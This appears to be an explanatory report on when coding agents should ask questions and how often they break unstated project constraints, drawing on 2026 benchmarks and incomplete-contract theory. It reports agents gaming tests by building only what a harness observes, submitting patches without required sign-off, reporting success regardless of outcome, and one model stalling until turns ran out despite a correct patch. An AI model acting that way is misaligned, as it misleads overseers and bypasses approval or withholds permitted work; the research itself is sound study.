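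Sometimes the person asked does not know the answer either. If r is the chance that asking prevents the mistake, the condition becomes p × r × C > A. If an agent had proposed `distinct()` to Django's maintainers before anyone saw it fail, they would probably have told it to go ahead, since one of them merged that fix.

A more serious weakness of the rule is that the agent has to estimate p. If the true chance that somebody needs the database is 1 in 100 but the agent puts it at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from guessing seems to be only 1.2 minutes, so the agent does not ask. If it never occurs to the agent that anybody might need the database, p is effectively zero, and the agent will not ask whatever the value of C. Missing knowledge tends to cause this error, because the agent lacks the fact that would have raised a doubt.

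A fixed rule, such as asking for confirmation before every deletion of live data, partly avoids the problem because it depends on the type of action, which the agent can usually identify, rather than on whether the agent has doubts. It also leads to some unnecessary questions.

### Gaps that agents do not notice

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens when different parts of the same instructions are missing. The researchers ran 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs, with five models in four harnesses. Each task had a complete version and several weakened ones. The table shows the complete version and the three weakened versions that leave something out entirely.

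| What was missing | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimated gain in "did both" if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | Not applicable |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

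Nobody replied to the agents' questions in the experiment. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete version.

An agent that isn't told its goal soon has nothing to do, so it has a reason to ask, while one that isn't told its constraints can finish the job as easily as before, and little prompts it to ask. The contrast between the table's rows is more informative than the exact rates. The zero partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers planted tools that gave access to forbidden material and then removed the instruction forbidding it. They also tested no Claude models.

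One way to detect a gap is to have a model write several versions of a program and compare how they behave. If the versions differ, the request probably allows more than one reading, and the agent can ask which one the user meant. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that an earlier system of this kind, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary questions, and proposes a way to filter them. But the comparison misses a gap when every version makes the same assumption. For example, it would not have prompted a question about the 60 matching approaches to error handling in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

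Agents also miss gaps that do prevent them from finishing correctly. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) adapted 150 software tasks and 150 database queries so that each contained three to five gaps. For example, a task might not specify what value a program should return when it fails to read its input, or two requirements might contradict each other. The agents could use a tool to question a simulated person, who supplied the missing information only if the question was about one of the gaps. The table gives the results for the software tasks. A task counts as passed if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

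| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The pass rates understate how good the agents were at asking, because passing required resolving every gap. An agent that finds each gap with a probability of 35%, independently of the others, will find all four in a task only 0.35⁴ ≈ 1.5% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost always failed without asking. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but even that share was never much above a third. Newer, stronger models are now available and may notice more gaps.

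The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted its work.

On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before starting will miss gaps that only show up during the work.

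Agents may be especially likely to miss gaps in a team's conventions. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' work with lists of what they needed to establish before writing code. The agents were most reliable on the purpose and scope of a change. Codex covered only about 42% of the expected points on how the code was organised and about the same share on what the data meant.

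Training can make a model better at choosing when to ask. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. The model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, which suggests that it had learned something more general than what to ask about databases.

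### What asking achieves

Agents do much better when their instructions require them to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client for as long as it liked, but then had to build the software without further help.

| Model | Passed with no client contact | Passed after asking | Passed with full requirements from the start |
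|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna closed 62% of the gap between no contact and full requirements by asking questions, and GLM-5.3 Flash closed 52%. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of tasks after asking, the most of the nine models tested, but Li and colleagues did not test it with no contact or with full requirements.

These results are probably better than those an agent would achieve on an old company codebase. The instructions told the agents to clarify critical details, so they did not have to suspect that information was missing before they asked. The simulated client knew every requirement and was always available, and a second model checked its replies for accuracy. Each task was a new project with no long history of incidents and exceptions to ask about.

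The original conversations between clients and freelancers also suggest that early questions may not bring out every requirement. When requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69% of them came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. The rest came up later, when a freelancer who had asked questions only at the start might already have been building the wrong thing.

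A clear way to ask also helps when the agent knows it is blocked. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks they could not finish without outside help, for example because the source folder was read-only. The agents usually saw enough evidence of this within a few steps, but in 34.0% of runs they carried on until they reached the 80-step limit. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the figure to 6.7%.

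High stakes should also make an agent more willing to ask, because they raise C. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this on 69 kinds of task in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. They worded each request in 32 ways, varying how clearly it identified the action and the target. In half of the wordings, the action affected a contained system, and in the other half it affected a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo.

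The signs of higher stakes barely made the agents less likely to act. In more than half of the runs in which they acted, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the user intended. Ji and colleagues had switched off the prompts that normally ask a user to approve each command, so these rates do not show how the products behave under their default settings. The agents could still have ended their turn with a question.

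### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions would also ask more often on complex tasks, because they contain more decisions.

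By Claude's own classification, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. When users interrupted, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. At least some of those users had probably noticed a gap that the agent had not asked about. The data cannot show how many gaps neither side noticed. It also comes from late 2025 and early 2026, before the current models.

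### Agents that each hold part of the knowledge

The person who gives an agent a task may not know the answer to its question, and the colleague who does may have an agent too. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns SWE-bench issues into 250 scenarios for teams of four or five agents. Each agent acts for a different person and has notes and records that the others cannot read.

Each agent also held part of the authority over the change. Only the implementer could edit the code. A reviewer had to approve the change, and a code owner had to approve the files it touched. Another agent recorded the tests and was the only one that could submit the patch. In 150 of the scenarios, a fifth agent responsible for quality, security or releases also had to sign off.

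The best team, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, resolved 35.2% of the issues. This probably understates its coding ability, because the simplified files the agents edited began with a two-line comment that is not in the real projects, and patches that included it would not apply. Across the three frontier teams, 225 of the 328 patches that failed to apply had this problem.

A software fault produced the most interesting result. In the scenarios with a fifth agent, that agent could not open its database tables and had to rely on its written notes alone.

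| Team's model | Issues resolved | Completed the required process | Runs without the fifth agent's sign-off, out of 150 | What usually happened in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2% | 78.4% | 52 | Submitted the patch anyway in 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8% | 47.2% | 120 | Waited until the turns ran out in 114 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6% | 53.2% | 68 | Submitted the patch anyway in 64 |

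Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious, but its caution delayed its teams. They could take more than 90 turns, and the runs in which they completed the process took a median of 13. In 20 of the runs that used every turn, the team already had a correct patch. The other two models avoided this delay by submitting changes that nobody had properly cleared.

The agents' instructions spelled out the process, including what each agent had to consult, so teams that submitted without sign-off either failed to apply a rule they knew or set it aside. The fifth agent had these instructions but lacked the evidence to make its decision. Wang and colleagues therefore tested how agents cope with knowledge that is divided among them, and they say the benchmark does not measure whether agents discover unwritten norms.

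A human employee who could not open a table would normally report the fault to someone who could fix it. Every participant in the benchmark was an agent, and none could repair the tables, so the benchmark cannot show whether Opus 5.5 would have asked a person for help.

Incomplete records caused a separate problem. Some changes required edits to several files, and the opening message listed all of those files, but the owners' private records often named only one. Frontier teams left required files unchanged in 33 runs of these scenarios. In 25 of those runs, the records named none of the missed files. The agents may have mistaken a partial record for a complete one.

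### Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses when to ask and when to carry on. The version published in January 2026 says Claude may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high, because it often cannot verify what it is told or see the wider situation. It also tells Claude to attend to standards the user has not stated, and to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for would prohibit if asked.

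The constitution says that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question while continuing with other work, or make choices that are easy to reverse. Pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, takes a similar approach in its versions from late 2025. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. When little is at stake, it can guess and state its assumption, but it should generally confirm its plan before an action with side effects, such as sending an email. On longer tasks, it should stay within an agreed scope that sets out acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval. It should also prefer reversible steps, for instance by backing up a file before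 changing it.

Both documents broadly follow the ask-or-guess rule, so they share its weakness. To avoid an action that people would prohibit if asked, an agent has to predict their answer, and if it lacks the relevant knowledge, it may confidently predict a yes. The advice on destructive actions is easier to follow because the agent only has to recognise what kind of action it is about to take. Even then, a guideline only describes how an agent is meant to behave. Signs of high stakes did little to stop the agents that Ji and colleagues tested, which included Claude Code and Codex.

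### Caution and delegation

The case for caution is that a wrong action can do far more harm than an unnecessary question. In the database example, one wrong deletion does as much harm as 2,400 unnecessary questions. The user often cannot warn the agent in advance, because the user does not know that it is about to misidentify a database.

But people delegate work to save their attention. Suppose a task would take a developer an hour, and the agent asks ten questions that each take five minutes to answer. The developer saves only ten minutes, and reviewing the code will probably take at least that long. For a task like this, most of the questions would be worth asking only if they concerned serious risks.

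Asking constantly also makes each request less effective. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may have been for harmless commands, but users may also have stopped reading the prompts. If a user reads only one prompt in ten, r can be no more than 0.1. Asking about the database would still be worthwhile, since it would take at most five minutes and save up to 12 on average, but at least 108 of the 120 minutes of expected loss would remain.

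As Claude Code users gain experience, they move away from approving every step. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells an agent, though its users' behaviour is consistent with the argument. However, a deletion takes only a moment, so an interruption can come too late to stop it.

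Developers' own instructions to agents make similar distinctions. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 files of rules that developers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. The developers told agents to stop and ask when a request was ambiguous, when the stakes were high or when something blocked the work. They also told agents not to ask what a tool could look up and, in some low-stakes cases, to work out the intention themselves. If a test had no description, for example, the agent was to infer its purpose from the name.

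Some developers wanted each question to come with two to four suggested answers. This makes questions quicker to answer, so more of them are worth asking. If choosing an answer takes two minutes instead of five, the ten questions in the earlier example take 20 minutes, and delegating the task saves 40 minutes, not counting review time.

Dong and colleagues also interviewed 15 experienced engineers, who expected junior developers to ask questions and learn the team's norms over time. They expected an agent to improve only if its user actively guided it. Answering a junior developer's question can save time later, because someone who learns once that the company must keep old invoices will not need to ask again. If nobody saves the answer for an agent, repeating a five-minute explanation in 20 sessions would take 100 minutes.

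## Why an omitted constraint tends to be violated

Economists and AI researchers have given several reasons to expect that an agent will tend to violate a constraint it has neither found nor asked about, although it could satisfy the constraint by chance. These reasons all start from the fact that nobody can state everything they want.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what should happen in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties overlook some possibilities and find others too costly to negotiate or enforce. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, argues that people who give an AI system an objective leave things out for much the same reasons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) point to this parallel in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

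Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because culture and law supply implied terms. If a family hires movers and the contract doesn't mention a vase in the hall, the movers still walk around it, because they know that people object to breakages and that their firm would have to pay. A coding agent has learned many general norms like this in training, but it has had little chance to learn the norms of a particular company. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can connect an incomplete instruction with the institutions around it, as people do.

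Language models can fill some gaps well. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked models to predict it from the remaining text. The models recovered it nearly nine times in ten, so a document can imply much more than it states. But these models were told that a term was missing, and they had the rest of the contract to work from. An agent often has only a few sentences and no indication of where the gaps are.

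### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room with a vase in the way. Because the objective mentions only the box, it implicitly gives the vase no value, and the robot will knock the vase over if that saves even a little time. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but could not list everything else in the room that the robot might damage.

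Amodei and colleagues expect a robot that is indifferent to its surroundings to cause side effects that are harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. An unbroken vase was informative about Alice's preferences for the same reason. This also applies to an old codebase, where an arbitrary change is more likely to undo somebody's deliberate decision than to improve on it.

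Today's coding agents have side effects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents made unintended changes to the body of existing code in up to 59% of cases on coding tasks. On system tasks, they left behind unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs. They rarely changed a function's signature, which determines how other code calls it, and tests would probably have exposed such a change quickly.

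Amodei and colleagues hope that a system could learn to avoid side effects in general, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. That could work for widely shared constraints, such as not deleting live data. It would help less with institutional constraints because they vary between organisations. One company must keep a departed customer's invoices, while another may have promised to erase everything.

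### The omitted-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that pursuing an incomplete objective can eventually do more harm than good. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, each a number measuring something a person values. The person's utility, U(s), rises with each attribute. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Once the resources are used up, one attribute can increase only if another falls. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value, bᵢ.

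The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches, or gets as close as possible to, the highest achievable value. If the world settles into a final state s*, the first theorem states that:

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

In the final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and score higher on the proxy, so the state would not be final.

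Their example is a website whose owner cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The owner's utility is the sum of the four values. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 5 of each, giving a utility of 20. If the robot's proxy objective covers only revenue and engagement, the robot raises both to √50, or about 7.1, and reduces the other two to zero. This raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the owner's utility from 20 to 14.1.

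The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives the conditions under which utility eventually falls below any chosen level u, however low. For every u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that any sufficiently extreme state is either impossible or undesirable, so no gain in revenue could compensate for an unlimited loss of well-being. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The result then holds for every incomplete proxy that rises continuously with each attribute it lists.

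### How far a coding agent meets the conditions

| Condition in the theorem | A coding agent working towards passing tests |
|---|---|
| The objective omits something people value | Met: tests leave out many design rules, promises and approvals |
| Valued things compete for limited resources | Sometimes met: keeping old invoices takes extra work, but `Exists()` takes little more effort than `distinct()` |
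| More of the proxy is always better | Not met: once every test passes, the score cannot rise |
| The system pursues only the proxy and never stops | Mostly not met: the model has habits from training and stops when it judges the task done |
| An omitted attribute can fall very low | Depends on access: an agent could destroy a whole live database, but an untidy function does limited harm |

The theorem therefore does not predict that a coding agent will break every omitted constraint. In the Django case, the agent gained nothing by choosing `distinct()` over `Exists()`. It probably just wrote the most familiar fix. The theorem is more relevant to constraints that take effort to satisfy.

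Training may also explain this tendency better than the details of any single task. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software that rejected malformed requests but did not flag poor choices or breaches of policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the outcome was right. The paper suggests that models learn to treat a task as complete once the code runs, because training gives them plenty of feedback on whether it does.

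*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft that shows what can happen to unmeasured requirements when an agent can see its score. The researchers asked two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. A set of 222 tests checked the behaviour of a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

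In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They produced real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In another twelve runs, the agents could run the tests but not read the test code. In eleven of these, they used the tests and passed 221 or 222, but in seven of those eleven the demo page did some of the library's work, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

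The instructions had explicitly required a reusable library, so missing knowledge does not explain this result. The agents neglected something they had been told about but the tests did not measure. The sample is small, and the Claude agent was much less affected, but it also left out things that nobody scored. It wrote its own test files and the file needed to publish the library in all three runs without the tests, and wrote neither in any of the six runs with them.

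Asking agents to write their own tests may not make up for an omitted constraint. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents' tests check what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. The robot can leave every omitted attribute as it is, or the person can regularly revise the objective after seeing the results. The first is hard to do without knowing what the omitted attributes are, and even a small change can affect them, as the one-line `distinct()` patch did. Code review resembles the second, but that approach is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. An agent that produces changes faster than anyone can review them may not meet these conditions.

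### An illustrative risk model

A simple model shows how small chances of a violation add up. Suppose a project has n = 20 unstated constraints, and each is relevant to a given change with probability q = 5%. On average, one constraint is relevant per change. Let c be the probability that whoever makes the change satisfies a relevant constraint. The chance of violating any particular constraint is then q × (1 − c), and:

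P(at least one violation) = 1 − [1 − q(1 − c)]ⁿ

For an agent that satisfies a relevant constraint 55% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.45)²⁰ = 1 − 0.9775²⁰ ≈ 37%

For an experienced colleague who satisfies 95%:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)²⁰ = 1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 5%

All these inputs are assumptions, but a rate of 55% is at least plausible. Agents in *SWE-Gate* (2026) broke the constraints in 34% of otherwise working repairs even when told what the constraints were.

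If a reviewer catches each violation with a probability of 80%, the chance that a given constraint is violated and missed falls to a fifth, or 0.45% for the agent. About 8.6% of the agent's changes would still contain a violation after review, which is more than the colleague's share before review. The table also shows what happens if the agent makes ten times as many changes.

| Who makes the changes | Changes per month | Changes with a violation before review | Changes with a violation after review |
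|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent | 100 | 37 | 9 |
| Agent | 1,000 | 366 | 86 |

At ten times the volume, the agent would have to satisfy 99.5% of relevant constraints to commit no more violations than the colleague. The last row also depends on the reviewer staying as careful with ten times as much to read. If the catch rate fell to 40%, about 238 changes with a violation would get through.

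The formula assumes that the constraints are independent, so that whether one is relevant or violated does not affect the chances for the others. Real constraints often cluster. In an extreme case, 5% of changes would touch a sensitive billing system where all 20 constraints applied, and the agent would either satisfy them all or violate them all. It would then violate constraints in only 2.25% of changes, but would violate all 20 each time. The average number of violations per change is 0.45 in both cases, so the average is more dependable than the 37% figure.

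### Copies of one model

A success rate of 55% could mean that the agent sometimes satisfies each constraint and sometimes breaks it, or that it always satisfies 11 of the 20 constraints and always breaks the other nine. In the second case, the chance that a change contains a violation is almost the same, at 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%, but the agent would break each of the nine about 50 times in 1,000 changes.

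The second pattern probably fits many design choices better. Zhu and colleagues' agents, for example, almost always made the same default choices. Programs from one model also tend to fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used majority voting to combine programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model.

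Using different models helps, but they share some mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs, written by various agents, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through all three points can be much larger. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

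*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so better models may not be more independent of each other. For example, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five leading models all invented the same 104 names for software packages that do not exist.

When an agent reviews code written by another copy of the same model, it can sometimes catch an error that the first copy had the knowledge to avoid, as Sun and colleagues found with security flaws. But if neither copy knows about a promise to a customer, the reviewer will probably approve a change that breaks it. The 80% catch rate in the risk model would then be far too high.

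Shared mistakes are not worse in every way. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question several objections to relying on one algorithm in fields such as hiring and lending. In the coding example, repetition makes a problem easier to notice. A team that identified the nine constraints could address all 450 expected violations with nine rules, provided the agents followed them.

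### Severity and reversibility

The number of violations is a poor measure of the harm they do. Correcting all 450 at ten minutes each would take 75 hours, but a single violation that destroyed the database in the earlier example would waste 200.

AI safety researchers have long given special attention to irreversible side effects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which an agent has to push a box out of its way. The objective does not include the box, and the shortest route leaves it stuck in a corner. A slightly longer route leaves it where the agent could move it back.

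Most actions by today's agents can be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a million calls would still include about 8,000 irreversible actions. Claude classified each call individually, often without information about the systems behind it.

Whether an action can be undone may depend on institutional context. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility and by default requires confirmation for three of them. Its software does not make backups, so the organisation has to supply any that recovery depends on. An agent that does not know how long the company keeps its backups may wrongly assume that a deletion is safe. Reversibility also differs from severity. A company can technically recover from an hour's outage even if it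 lost a major customer's trust, while an email with a harmless typo cannot be unsent.

### Human developers break unstated rules too

People also break unstated rules, and they make the same mistakes as each other. A developer proposed `distinct()` for Django long before an agent did. Ron and colleagues based their experiment on a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers worked separately from the same specification. The programs in that study also failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

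The 95% in the risk model is for an experienced colleague, and a contractor in the first week might do no better than the agent. The larger difference may be that the contractor learns from being corrected. Suppose a newcomer knows 11 of the 20 constraints at the start and learns each of the others by breaking it once. They will commit nine violations in total, probably most of them within the first 100 changes. An agent with the same nine gaps, whose corrections nobody saves, will commit about 45 violations in every 100 changes for as long as it works on the project.

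Human teams also let their code deteriorate, though some evidence suggests that agents do so faster. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs without being told to look after quality. In 77% of the runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. This happened less often, and to a smaller degree, in the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison is rough, because the agents were building new programs and many of the projects were established.

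Agents have one advantage over newcomers, which is that a team can correct them all at once by saving the correction where every agent will load it, whereas new colleagues might each have to make the mistake first.

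## How often agents' code breaks project constraints

Functional tests leave many constraints unchecked, so researchers who want to count violations need another source of constraints and a way to judge code against them. In three studies published in 2026, Yu and colleagues drew constraints from old code reviews and used language models as judges, *SWE-Gate* turned review comments into tests, and METR asked maintainers whether they would merge agents' patches.

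### Constraints from old code reviews

Yu and colleagues, who also documented the Django example, released the SWE-Shield benchmark in April 2026. It contains 495 issues from six open-source projects, matched with 1,787 design constraints. The easier set covers Django and the algebra library SymPy, and its human fixes change 13 lines on average. Its issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for unfair tests. The harder set comes from SWE-bench Pro, where the fixes average 198 lines.

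To find the constraints, a language model read review discussions six comments at a time and extracted suggestions about design. It compared the code before and after each review to see whether the contributor had adopted the suggestions. It then merged suggestions about the same problem into a constraint, which lists the acceptable options and when each applies. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 of the resulting 10,885 constraints and found 90.4% valid. Annotators reviewed 2,458 proposed matches between constraints and issues, and kept the 1,787 that were relevant and specific enough to check.

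The agents worked without seeing the constraints. Three language models then voted on whether each patch satisfied each constraint, violated it or fell outside its scope. A patch counts as satisfying only if it meets every applicable constraint, and as violating if it breaks any.

| Agent and model | Set | Passed the tests | Satisfied all applicable constraints | Violated at least one | No constraint applied |
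|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Easier | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easier | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Easier | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harder | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Harder | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Harder | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
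| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harder | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |

On the harder set, the best model passed the tests about three times as often as the worst, but the share of patches that satisfied the constraints varied much less. Yu and colleagues measured the link between the two outcomes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It never exceeded 0.12, so whether a patch works is a poor guide to whether it fits the project's design. The agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, satisfied the constraints in 45% of the patches that passed the tests and 36% of those that failed.

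The low satisfaction rates understate how well the agents followed constraints. Up to a quarter of patches were not counted as satisfying the constraints only because none applied to them. A patch also had to meet every constraint that applied to its issue. An agent that met each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all four constraints on an issue only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time.

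On a sample of 318 patches, the verdicts of the models used as judges matched those of human experts 80.8% of the time, so differences of a few points between agents mean little. Yu and colleagues noticed that some patches that maintainers had approved did not fully meet the constraints either, but did not report how many. The results therefore cannot show that agents break these constraints more often than human contributors do.

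The four models on the harder set broke 377 different constraints between them, including 35 that every model broke. Yu and colleagues illustrate what agents miss with a Django function that locks a file. Django's developers wanted it to catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error Python raises when an operation would have to wait. The agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much wider class of operating-system errors, so the function could hide unrelated failures.

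Yu and colleagues also gave the agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, an agent told to prefer the project's existing minimum and maximum functions recognised that it should reuse them, but its patch still fell back on its own version in some situations. Pass rates dropped for every model except GPT-5. The researchers compared the revised patches only with the originals, so part of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

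### The same task with and without the rule

*SWE-Gate*, from September 2026, replaces the language-model judges with tests. It starts from review comments like one on Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor wanted Pydantic to omit certain extra fields when writing out data. The first version worked, but it changed the format of a public schema, a description of data that other programs rely on. The reviewer warned that this would break existing code and recommended adding the parameter `extras_ser_exclude_if` instead, which the contributor did.

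The request and the reviewer's objection need separate tests. A functional test can check that the right fields disappear from the output, and a constraint test can check that code written for the old schema still works. The contributor's first version would have passed the functional test but failed the constraint test.

To create each task, a language model takes a constraint from one project's reviews and finds a suitable place for it in another project. The model then inserts a bug there and writes tests and two repairs. The benchmark does not reuse the original pull requests, partly because their solutions may be in models' training data. In one task, a function that exports data accepts types it cannot handle. The repair must raise an error, and the constraint requires the error message to name the unsupported type.

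A task qualifies only if the tests give these results:

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | Passes | Not needed |
| With the inserted bug | Fails | Not needed |
| Natural repair that ignores the constraint | Passes | Fails |
| Repair that respects the constraint | Passes | Passes |

The third row shows that an agent can fix the bug and still break the constraint, and the fourth shows that it can fix the bug without breaking the constraint. A language model then screened the tasks further, and people inspected all those that remained. The final set has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects.

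Four models attempted every task twice, once with only the bug report and once with the report plus a sentence or so stating the constraint. Everything else stayed the same. The counts in this table for the report-only condition were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Working repairs, rule withheld | Share that met the rule | Working repairs, rule stated | Share that met the rule |
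|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 229 | 54.6% | 227 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 | 50.7% | 187 | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 | 54.2% | 202 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 20.8% | 28 | 46.4% |

For GPT-5.5, the share of working repairs that broke the rule fell from 45.4% to 29.5%:

(45.4 − 29.5) ÷ 45.4 ≈ 35%

Stating the rule removed about a third of the violations. The reduction was 27% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

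Most of the violations that disappeared probably happened because the agent didn't know the rule. That doesn't explain any of the violations that remained, though the agent may have lacked some other fact it needed to apply the rule correctly.

Even when told the rules, GPT-5.5 seemed to have difficulty applying some of them. It met 81.6% of constraints about distinguishing a missing value from an empty one, which often concern a single decision, but only 63.0% of those requiring a fix to cover more cases than the one reported and 62.5% of those about cleaning up resources. The last two types require an agent to look beyond the line that caused the bug. Some categories are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

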